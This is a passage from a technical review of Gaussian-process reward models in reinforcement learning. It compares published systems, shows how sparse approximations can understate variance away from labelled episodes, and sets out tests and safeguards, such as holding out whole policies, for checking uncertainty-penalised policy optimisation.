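Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on thousands of labelled pairs. Several reward learners built on Gaussian processes worked with far fewer labels, and two of them used neither inducing points nor random features. One is Lindner and colleagues' system, which picks queries that help separate the best candidate policies. The other comes from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), which extends the 2020 paper *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*.

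Two systems that learn from other kinds of data use inducing points. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, infer a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati (2026), in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, model how much future reward each state leads to.

| System | Training data | Amount | Approximation | Check of the variance away from the data |
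|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, Gaussian process | Simulated ratings and comparisons | Up to 500 | None | None reported |
| Lindner and colleagues, neural network | Simulated comparisons | 1,400 | Laplace, last layer only | None reported |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Simulated and human comparisons | Up to 200 simulated, 15 per person and method | Laplace, full kernel matrix | Log likelihood on a varied test set, not split by distance |
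| Jin and colleagues | Demonstrations | 64 or 128 in the illustrated examples | FITC and DTC | None, since predictions have no variance |
| Roy and colleagues | Steps with known rewards | 7–20% of standard offline data sets | SVGP, 5,000–25,000 inducing points | Maps and curves, no exact process for comparison |

### Exact inference from a few ratings

Lindner and colleagues used only simulated experts, programs with access to the true reward. In one task, a robot has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rates short clips of its behaviour. After 20 ratings, they trained a policy on the predicted rewards and measured its regret, the return it lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

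| How the learner chose clips | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Their rule, new candidate policies after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Their rule, candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

For a Gaussian process, the clip with the largest predictive variance gives the most information about the reward. Querying those clips worked no better than choosing clips at random. The successful rule uses the variance of the difference in return between two policies, which depends on the covariances between states. An approximation that computes individual variances accurately but drops the residual covariances, as some software does, could therefore still lead this rule to poor queries.

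The rule took about 40 hours per task, compared with two to three for the others. Retraining the candidate policies was the slowest part, and doing it only once cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. Lindner and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the extra inference needed to choose each query. Inducing points would not have helped, because factoring the kernel matrix for 20 labels takes fewer than 3,000 operations.

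The rule concentrates its queries on behaviour that might be optimal, so it finds better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. In small test environments, its average error over all states was usually larger than that of the other rules. This is acceptable when only the best policy matters, but ranking a million episodes requires labels for mediocre and bad ones too.

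For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and applied a Laplace approximation to its last layer. They trained it on 1,400 comparisons in each of eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the policies learned faster than with random queries, but they did worse in a few tasks.

The last layer of this network has only 64 weights, and all of the model's uncertainty comes from them. Enough varied comparisons could therefore cause variance starvation, as with too few random Fourier features. The experiments measured only the return of the resulting policies, so they can't show whether variance starvation occurred.

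### Exact inference from comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues describe each robot trajectory with two to ten features and ask which of two trajectories is better. They use a Laplace approximation to handle the non-Gaussian answers because it is faster than expectation propagation, which is more accurate. They keep the full kernel matrix.

Comparisons leave the reward undetermined up to a constant, so the model fixes it at zero for one reference trajectory $\bar x$. Starting from a squared exponential kernel $k$ with unit variance, the new kernel is

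$$k(x,x')-k(x,\bar x)\,k(\bar x,x')$$

A noiseless score at $\bar x$ would give the same result. Before any answers, the new function variance at $x$ is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho = k(x,\bar x)$. Under the original kernel, the difference between the rewards at $x$ and $\bar x$ has variance $2(1-\rho)$. The new variance is $(1+\rho)/2$ times that, so it is about right near the reference trajectory but only half as large as it should be far from it.

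This error is small compared with those that misplaced inducing points can cause. However, the reference trajectory always has zero variance, whether or not the expert has seen anything like it. If we subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score, the reference trajectory receives no penalty, so it should be similar to ones the expert has seen.

Choosing the most informative pair from a pool of 1,000 trajectories took 83 seconds on average, and Bıyık and colleagues found it too computationally demanding to go beyond 200 queries. They mention scalable Gaussian processes as an option for larger data sets but leave them out of their study. The kernel matrix is not the main obstacle at this size, because 200 comparisons involve at most 400 trajectories, and factoring a 400-by-400 matrix takes only about 21 million operations.

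The search is the slow part, because 1,000 trajectories form about 500,000 pairs. Computing the exact joint covariance of all 1,000 trajectories once would remove most of this time. That takes about 560 million operations, or less than a tenth of a second at ten billion operations per second. The variance of the difference between any two trajectories can then be calculated from three entries of the covariance matrix.

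A million episodes form $5\times10^{11}$ pairs, so choosing one query at the reported speed would take more than two years. Bıyık and colleagues also tested a faster version, which always includes the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and searches only for the other one. It took 0.12 seconds per query, which would grow to about two minutes for a million episodes. In the swimming task, which had ten features, the faster version found better trajectories than the full search throughout the 200 queries. But it was poor at predicting comparisons in general, so it has the same drawback for scoring a pool as Lindner and colleagues' rule.

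Ten participants taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each participant gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, and the robot learned a reward over its shot speed and angle without knowing where the targets were. After 15 comparisons, the Gaussian process with actively chosen queries predicted 74% of held-out answers. A linear model with active queries and a Gaussian process with random queries each predicted 62%. Participants rated the best shot under the active Gaussian process at 6.9 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the linear model and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random queries. These ratings are better evidence that the method worked than the prediction results, because the held-out set had only five comparisons per person, so 74% means 37 correct answers out of 50 and 62% means 31.

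The simulations came closer to testing unfamiliar behaviour. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a car that creeps back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues kept only test trajectories separated by a minimum distance. They warn that in a very large test set, where dull trajectories dominate, random queries can look as good as active ones or better. The same could happen with a pool of episodes, where average accuracy mostly reflects the most common behaviour.

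They reported accuracy and log likelihood over the whole test set. A badly wrong variance could lower the log likelihood, but an average over all pairs doesn't show whether the variance was too small far from the training trajectories.

### Inducing points for demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, instead of learning from scores. Jin and colleagues assume that a demonstrator is more likely to choose actions that lead to more future reward. The probability of a demonstrated action therefore depends on the rewards of all the states that might follow. Calculating it requires solving a planning problem, so averaging it over a Gaussian distribution of rewards is impractical.

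Their model stacks two layers of Gaussian processes, both with inducing points. The first layer turns the features of each state into a new representation, and the second predicts the reward from that representation. The first layer uses FITC, which keeps the residual variances. The second uses DTC, which sets the residual variance to zero, so the rewards at the inducing points determine the reward of every state. A single planning calculation then gives the probability of the demonstrations.

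This choice makes training practical but removes the function variance. The approximate posterior is a point mass on one set of rewards at the inducing points, which amounts to setting $S=0$ in an SVGP. Jin and colleagues give the full Bayesian prediction for new states but use point estimates because the integral takes too much computation.

Adding the residual variance back at prediction time would take little computation, but the reward at a state next to an inducing point would still seem certain even if no demonstration had come near that state. A useful variance would need an estimate of the uncertainty at the inducing points.

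The tests of the predicted rewards were more demanding. In one benchmark, each cell of a grid holds a red or blue dot at random, and the cell's features are the colours of the nine dots in the 3×3 block centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue and 0 otherwise, so changing one dot can turn the best reward into the worst. A standard kernel on the nine colours treats cells that differ by one dot as similar. A shorter lengthscale would separate them, but the model could then learn little about patterns it had not seen.

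An earlier single-layer Gaussian process method did well on the grid where it had demonstrations. On a new grid without demonstrations, the two-layer model did much better than the single-layer method because its learned representation grouped cells with equal rewards. Predicting rewards on a new grid resembles scoring unlabelled episodes, but this experiment tests only the predicted rewards. If the representation had put a new pattern in the wrong group, the model would have had no variance that could reveal the mistake.

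### An SVGP for values

Roy and colleagues use an SVGP for a problem that looks similar but has no missing labels. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its reward. Their agent may also collect some new data. The SVGP models the value of each state, which is the total future reward the agent expects from there, with later rewards counting for less. The agent uses the variance of this model to decide where to explore.

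Roy and colleagues chose an SVGP because exact inference was infeasible for large offline data sets. They used between 5,000 and 25,000 inducing points, initialised at cluster centres of the recorded states. This initialisation is safer than clustering a pool of unscored episodes, because every recorded state has a training target. With 25,000 inducing points, the matrix $S$ has 625 million entries. They acknowledge that training takes more computation than with purely neural methods.

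Unlike an expert's score, the training target for a state includes a prediction. It is the state's immediate reward plus 0.99 times the predicted value of the next state. Suppose the data contain 100 steps from one familiar state, all leading to the same unfamiliar state. The SVGP treats these as 100 independent measurements, so the variance of the familiar state's value becomes very small. But most of that value is a guess about the next state. If the next state's value has variance 1, the familiar state's value should have a variance of at least $0.99^2$, or about 0.98. A small variance therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate value, even if the SVGP matches the exact Gaussian process.

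Roy and colleagues simulated poor coverage by removing most of the recorded data, including whole regions of the mazes. The table gives their average normalised score for each type of task.

| Tasks | Offline data only | Random exploration | Exploration guided by the SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running tasks | 38.3 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Six mazes with a simple agent | −6.2 | 50.2 | 134.7 |
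| Four mazes with a four-legged robot | 62.7 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

Exploring with the variance clearly helped in the mazes, but in the walking and running tasks, random exploration achieved nearly all of the improvement. None of the baselines explored with another measure of uncertainty, such as an ensemble or the distance to the nearest recorded state. The results therefore show that directed exploration helps in mazes, but not that it needs an accurate variance.

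Of the four Gaussian process systems, this is the only one with a plot of the variance in regions without data. In one maze, the variance was high near unexplored bottlenecks and dead ends and fell as the agent collected data there. This is the right pattern and modest evidence that an SVGP's variance can indicate gaps in its data. But Roy and colleagues did not compare the variance with that of an exact process or with the actual errors, so the plot doesn't show whether the variance is the right size.

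They also plot the average variance, which falls steadily as the agent explores, and present this as support for their theory. With a fixed kernel, the exact variance never rises when data are added, and a badly overconfident approximation would also produce a falling curve. The theory assumes exact posteriors, and no theorem in the paper covers the SVGP they used in the experiments.

### Reward models for language

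Language-model developers usually have tens of thousands of comparisons and a network that already represents text well. According to *RewardUQ*, most of those who want an uncertainty estimate use an ensemble and measure how much its members disagree. The framework compares four methods:

- An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the language model itself.
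- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model at prediction time to see how much the reward changes.
- A Bayesian linear layer on a frozen language model, with a Laplace approximation.

None of the four uses inducing points or random Fourier features. However, if the weights of the Bayesian linear layer have independent normal priors with precision $\lambda$, the reward is a Gaussian process with the linear kernel $k=z^\top z'/\lambda$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the language model's representations of two responses. Adding SNGP's random cosines to this layer would approximate a kernel that decreases with distance.

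The models trained on data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the final test used a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when trained on the smallest data set. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already trained on about 26 million other comparisons, which fits the advice to put a Gaussian process on a good pretrained representation.

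Two details of the framework affect the size of the uncertainty. The first is in the Bayesian linear layer. To make updates fast, *RewardUQ* leaves out the usual weight of each comparison in the Laplace approximation, $p(1-p)$. This weight is at most a quarter, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should, and where the comparisons dominate the prior, the variance is at most a quarter of what it should be. A scaling factor on the standard deviation can compensate, but a factor that is right for familiar responses will be too large for unfamiliar ones, where the prior dominates. It will overstate the uncertainty there, which is safer than understating it.

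The second detail is that *RewardUQ* gives each response its own interval and calls a preference confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. A Gaussian process gives a small variance to the difference in reward between two nearly identical responses, even when both are unfamiliar. The ranking score would not reflect this advantage, because it uses only the separate intervals.

*RewardUQ* also leaves out policy training, so that training problems don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its calibration results therefore apply to a fixed benchmark, not to a policy that moves steadily away from the labelled responses. The results are also averaged over the whole benchmark, so errors on the most unfamiliar responses may barely affect them.

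### Evidence on unlabelled episodes

The Gaussian process learners with few labels used exact kernel matrices, and the two systems that used inducing points were trained on demonstrations or known rewards. None of the systems described here fits a sparse or random-feature Gaussian process to an expert's scores for a few episodes, then uses it to score a large unlabelled pool and compares its variances with those of the exact process.

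Two earlier studies are partial precedents. Xu and colleagues used random Fourier features in a reward model but did not compare it with an exact Gaussian process. Zhang and colleagues scored unlabelled steps with a linear reward, which needs no kernel approximation.

The evidence for or against a particular approximation in this setting therefore comes from the theorems, small worked examples and regression tests in other fields. A direct comparison would be easy to run in a simulator like the corridor task, where a program can supply the true reward of every clip.

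## Testing whether the variance rises when the policy changes

Suppose a policy starts by producing episodes at $x=0$, where the expert has scored ten episodes, and training gradually moves it to $x=1$. The exact function variance of its episodes rises from 0.010 to 0.636. With an SVGP whose only inducing point is at $x=1$, the variance falls from 0.642 to 0.026. We can detect this error without new scores by comparing the approximate variance with the exact one. Checking the exact variance itself requires scores from policies that the model has not seen.

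### Comparing approximate and exact variances

The exact variance is usually affordable for a sample of episodes, even if it takes too long for the whole pool. With 200 labelled episodes of 500 steps and a summed kernel, a million exact variances take 14 hours, but 10,000 take about eight minutes. The comparison has five steps:

1. Give both models the same kernel, hyperparameters and noise variance, so that any difference comes from the approximation. Then repeat the comparison with the hyperparameters that each model learns for itself.
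2. Divide each feature by its lengthscale and find the distance from each unlabelled episode to the nearest labelled one. Sample equally from several ranges of distance, because a random sample consists mostly of the most common behaviour. Episodes made of steps have no single feature vector, so use their highest prior correlation with a labelled episode instead.
3. Divide the approximate function variance of each episode by the exact one, and report the lowest ratio in each range as well as the average. Leave out the noise variance, which hides errors. At $x=1$ in the example, the ratio is 0.04 for the function variance but 0.17 for the predictive variance.
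4. Measure how much the ranking of the episodes changes.
5. Repeat step 3 for each policy's average reward and for the difference between policies, which also tests the covariances.

The table compares the misplaced inducing point with the exact process on both sides of the labels, and shows why the average ratio is not enough.

| Distance from the labels, in lengthscales | Ratio on the inducing point's side | Ratio on the other side | Average |
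|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An average of 0.79 looks harmless, but it combines a variance 24 times too small with one that is too large.

For the ranking, we can use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare rankings of image models before and after a change in the images. For episodes at $x=0$, 1, 2 and 3, tau is 0.5 for the SVGP and −1 for the subset of regressors with its inducing point at $x=0$, which reverses the order completely.

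If the variance is badly wrong for one episode in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such episode. Adding the unlabelled episodes closest to each inducing point can help catch these errors, because the variance is most likely to be too small there.

### Holding out whole policies

To test the exact variance, we need to compare predictions with the expert's scores on held-out episodes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding what will be new when the model is in use and splitting the data at that level. Repeating a split does not help if it is at the wrong level. In reward learning the policy will be new, so we should hold out all the episodes from one policy, refit the model on the rest and predict the held-out scores. Refitting includes the hyperparameters, the inducing points and any representation trained on the labels.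 If the labels come from successive stages of training, the later stages make the best test.

A random split puts episodes from the same policy in both the training and test sets, so nearly every test episode has labelled neighbours close by. In the ten-label example, another episode at $x=0$ has a function variance of 0.010 under both the exact process and the subset of regressors. The subset of regressors would therefore pass a test on this split, even though its variance at $x=3$ is 800,000 times too small.

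Even at $x=0$, the test is insensitive to the function variance. Setting the function variance to zero would lower the predictive variance by 9%, from 0.110 to 0.100, but 200 held-out scores determine the predictive variance only to within about 10%. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about a materials-design platform, describes the same problem in chemistry, where researchers measure many small variations of a few successful materials. Random splits therefore overestimate how well a model will predict new materials, so the platform uses leave-one-cluster-out validation.

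For each held-out score, we can divide the squared error by the predictive variance. This standardised squared error should average 1. However, similar episodes from one policy share most of their error, so 25 of them may provide little more information about the function variance than one. With eight held-out policies, the average has a typical error of about 50%. That is precise enough to detect a variance 24 times too small, but we could miss an error of a factor of two. A simulator with a programmed reward can supply hundreds of policies and avoid this limit.

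The results should also include familiar episodes. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026), which tests a random-feature method on corrupted images, warns that a model can appear well calibrated by becoming uniformly uncertain. Such a model would pass a test on new policies alone but be useless for deciding which scores to trust.

With a simulator, we can also control the size of the change. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) alters the input features with a severity from 0 to 1. We could get a similar scale by mixing the actions of an old and a new policy in different proportions, then check whether the variance rises with the error.

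### How policy optimisation magnifies variance errors

A policy that is still learning does not visit episodes at random. Suppose it maximises the predicted score minus two standard deviations of the function, and the average label is 1. The table compares the exact process with the SVGP whose inducing point is at $x=1$.

| Model | $x$ | Predicted score | Penalty | Lowered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
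| Exact | 0 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.60 | 1.59 | −0.99 |
| SVGP | 0 | 0.97 | 1.60 | −0.63 |
| SVGP | 1 | 1.61 | 0.33 | 1.28 |

With the exact process, the lowered score is highest at $x=0$, so the policy stays with behaviour the expert has scored. With the SVGP, it is highest at $x=1$, where the variance is most understated. An inflated prediction also pushes the policy towards $x=1$, but the policy would move there without it. If the average label were zero, every predicted score would be zero, and the small penalty alone would still move the policy to $x=1$.

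The same thing happens when errors are rare. Suppose a pool of unfamiliar episodes all have a predicted score of 0 and an exact variance of 1, but an approximation gives 1% of them a variance of 0.1. The average ratio of approximate to exact variance is 0.99, but those episodes have a penalty of 0.63 instead of 2, so the policy always chooses one of them. A good average over the pool is weak evidence about the episodes that an optimised policy will produce.

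Work on language models describes this problem for predicted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that accurate predictions on the labelled distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error decision-dependent, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. An uncertainty penalty is supposed to counter this, but if the variance is wrong, the penalty fails where it is needed.

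*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This improves the reward model without new labels, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the new behaviour, and the ten-label example has none at $x=1$.

Training with an accurate variance can make a policy much less likely to do worse than the starting policy. In a three-option example in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), that chance fell from 39% without variance information to 0.15% with it.

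The size of the penalty matters too. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained robot policies in a learned simulation with an uncertainty penalty, which it multiplied by different coefficients. A coefficient of 1 worked well. At 0.5 or below, the policies exploited errors in the simulation and failed on the real dynamics, and at 2 or above they made no meaningful progress. Understating every uncertainty by half would have had the same effect as halving the coefficient.

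If the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, a variance ratio of 0.25 halves it. A lowest ratio below 0.25 is a good reason not to train a policy with the approximation, although one robot study isn't enough to establish a universal limit. The misplaced inducing point gives a ratio of 0.04, which clearly fails this check.

We can also look for such errors by training a trial policy on the approximate lowered score, then computing the exact variances of the episodes it produces. If the approximation is poor somewhere the policy can reach, the trial policy is much more likely to find the error than a random sample is.

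### Why one rescaling factor is not enough

A common remedy for poor variances is to multiply them all by a constant. Allison, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, do this for a Gaussian process that predicts each outcome from its 400 nearest labelled neighbours. They set aside $c$ labelled cases and compute the average standardised squared error:

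$$\alpha=\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^c\frac{(y_i-m(x_i))^2}{v(x_i)+\sigma^2}$$

Allison and colleagues then multiply the noise variance and the kernel's variance by $\alpha$. This leaves the predicted scores unchanged and multiplies every variance by $\alpha$, so the average standardised squared error on the calibration set becomes 1. No other constant gives a better log likelihood on that set. They add that the method also works for SVGP.

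Their theory explains why a single constant can be enough when data are plentiful. As the number of labels grows, the neighbours of a typical test case get closer, and errors in the kernel and lengthscale matter less. In the limit, calibration depends almost entirely on whether the noise variance is right. However, the theory applies to test cases from the region the labels cover, and the experiments used random splits, whereas a new policy's episodes may have no close neighbours.

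In the example with the misplaced inducing point, rescaling makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose the calibration episodes all lie at $x=0$, where the labels are. The SVGP's predictive variance there is 0.742, but the squared errors average about 0.110, so $\alpha$ is about 0.15. Multiplying by $\alpha$ lowers the function variance at $x=1$ from 0.026 to 0.004, which is about 160 times too small, and reduces the penalty from 0.33 to 0.13. For the subset of regressors, $\alpha$ is 1, so rescaling changes nothing.

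Calibrating on held-out policies would give a more useful constant, but multiplying the variances by any positive constant leaves their order unchanged. Correcting the variance at $x=1$ takes a factor of 24, which would raise the variance at $x=0$ to 15 when it should be 0.010, so the unfamiliar episode would still look more certain than the familiar one. A factor that varied with distance could restore the order, but estimating it would require scores at every distance, and moving the inducing points onto labelled episodes is much easier.

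Lehmann and colleagues found a similar limit in classifiers of satellite images. They used temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's outputs by one constant, and fitted the constant on clean images. For models pretrained on satellite images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderately heavy simulated cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

A tuned penalty coefficient is also a single constant, so, like rescaling, it can correct the overall size of the penalties but not their order. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the freely chosen coefficients in earlier reward-model work may be compensating for miscalibration.

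### Measurements under a change of inputs

The closest test of SVGP on a new group comes from cancer diagnosis. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on about 300,000 images from three hospitals and tested them on images from a fourth. They compared an SVGP with a low-rank Gaussian process that samples from the posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

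| Test | Calibration error, SVGP | Calibration error, low-rank process |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.087 | 0.049 |
| New hospital | 0.173 | 0.021 |

At the new hospital, the SVGP missed 30% of the tumours at the usual threshold, while the low-rank process missed 3%. The two ranked the images about equally well, so the SVGP's extra misses came from the size of its probabilities.

This is evidence that a standard SVGP can be badly calibrated on a new group, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two methods also handled inducing points and hyperparameters differently. The low-rank process kept its inducing points on training images and its kernel variance at 1, while the SVGP learned both. The two benchmarks also contain different data, so the rise from 0.087 to 0.173 doesn't measure the effect of changing hospitals.

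Lehmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they put an SVGP on top of 16 pretrained image models. The SVGP's calibration error was roughly half that of an ordinary linear classifier under heavy cloud, but three times as high on clean images (0.108 against 0.036). A model that was less confident on every image could produce the same result, so this is weak evidence that the SVGP's uncertainty rose because the cloudy images were unfamiliar.

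Gaussian processes can also give intervals that are too wide. *Path-length dependence of parton energy loss across collision systems* (2026) trained one on collisions between some kinds of atomic nuclei and used it to predict the results for a kind held out of training. Over four such tests, the Gaussian process's 68% intervals contained 97% of the measurements. A gradient-boosted model was about as accurate, but its 68% intervals contained none of them.

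*SPARC* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined three Gaussian processes to rank catalysts outside the range of its initial data, which for one reaction covered only cobalt levels 1 to 3. As the search moved beyond that range, the model became more uncertain but still ranked high-performing candidates highly. A reward learner needs to do both, though its variance can rise and still be too small.

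*Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) shows that good calibration can fail to carry over to unfamiliar data. On galaxies similar to the training set, the method's 90% intervals contained between 89.0% and 90.6% of the outcomes at every level of brightness. The less the galaxies resembled the training set, the further the method fell behind a competing model. According to the paper, good coverage of outcomes also doesn't validate the uncertainty about the underlying function, which is the uncertainty that reward learners need.

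### When the exact variance gives no warning

Theoretical work often assumes that the variance is reliable. *UBP2* (2026), which learns a Gaussian process reward from preferences, assumes that some multiple of the standard deviation bounds the error. *SOMBRL* (2025) specifies that, with high probability, the bound must hold at every input and at every stage of learning. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption very common and says that without it, uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. Gaussian processes satisfy the assumption if the true function has a bounded norm under the kernel in use, but in practice the kernel may be wrong.

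A change that is missing from the kernel's features can't raise the variance. If a crushed box has the same representation as a firm grip, its exact function variance is 0.010, and the approximate variance may match it perfectly. Suppose the model predicts 0.99 and the expert scores the crushed box −1. The error is six predictive standard deviations, but we learn this only if the expert sees the episode, and a query rule based on variance will not select it.

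Lehmann and colleagues' results are consistent with this danger. Calibration error tended to increase more in image models whose representations changed less under corruption, though the least overconfident model also had a rigid representation. With ordinary linear classifiers, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but this benefit disappeared as corruption became severe.

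A simple safeguard is to send the expert a random sample of low-variance episodes from each new policy. If 10% of the low-variance episodes contain a crushed box, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

A lengthscale that is too long causes a different failure, because it makes even the exact variance too small. If the true lengthscale is 1 but the model uses 3, the exact variance at $x=1$ is 0.114 instead of 0.636, and the penalty falls from 1.59 to 0.68. Comparing an approximation with this exact process would not reveal the mistake, because both use the same lengthscale. The distances in the test would also be wrong, so an episode three true lengthscales from the labels would appear to be one away.

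*Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) places a Gaussian process on a policy's parameters and acknowledges that the variance leaves out uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Zheng and colleagues varied one hyperparameter, the lengthscale, using 50,000 training images. Raising it from 49 to 200 increased the calibration error from 0.050 to 0.072 but left accuracy at 92.3%, so choosing a lengthscale by accuracy would have missed the difference.

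With few labels, it is safer to compute the variance for every lengthscale whose log marginal likelihood is within about two units of the maximum, and use the largest result. In the ten-label example, the labelled episodes are identical, so their labels can't rule out any lengthscale, and the variance for a different episode at $x=1$ could be anything from 0.010 to 1.

Finally, the scores may be wrong. Suppose the camera can't see the back of the box, and the expert gives full marks to ten grips that crack it there. The function variance at those episodes is still 0.010, because it doesn't depend on the scores, and more mistaken labels would lower it further. A policy that learns to crack boxes this way stays in the labelled region, so its variance should not rise. Asking the expert to watch the same video again would not help. Finding the error requires a different kind of evidence, such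 as a second camera or an inspection of the box.
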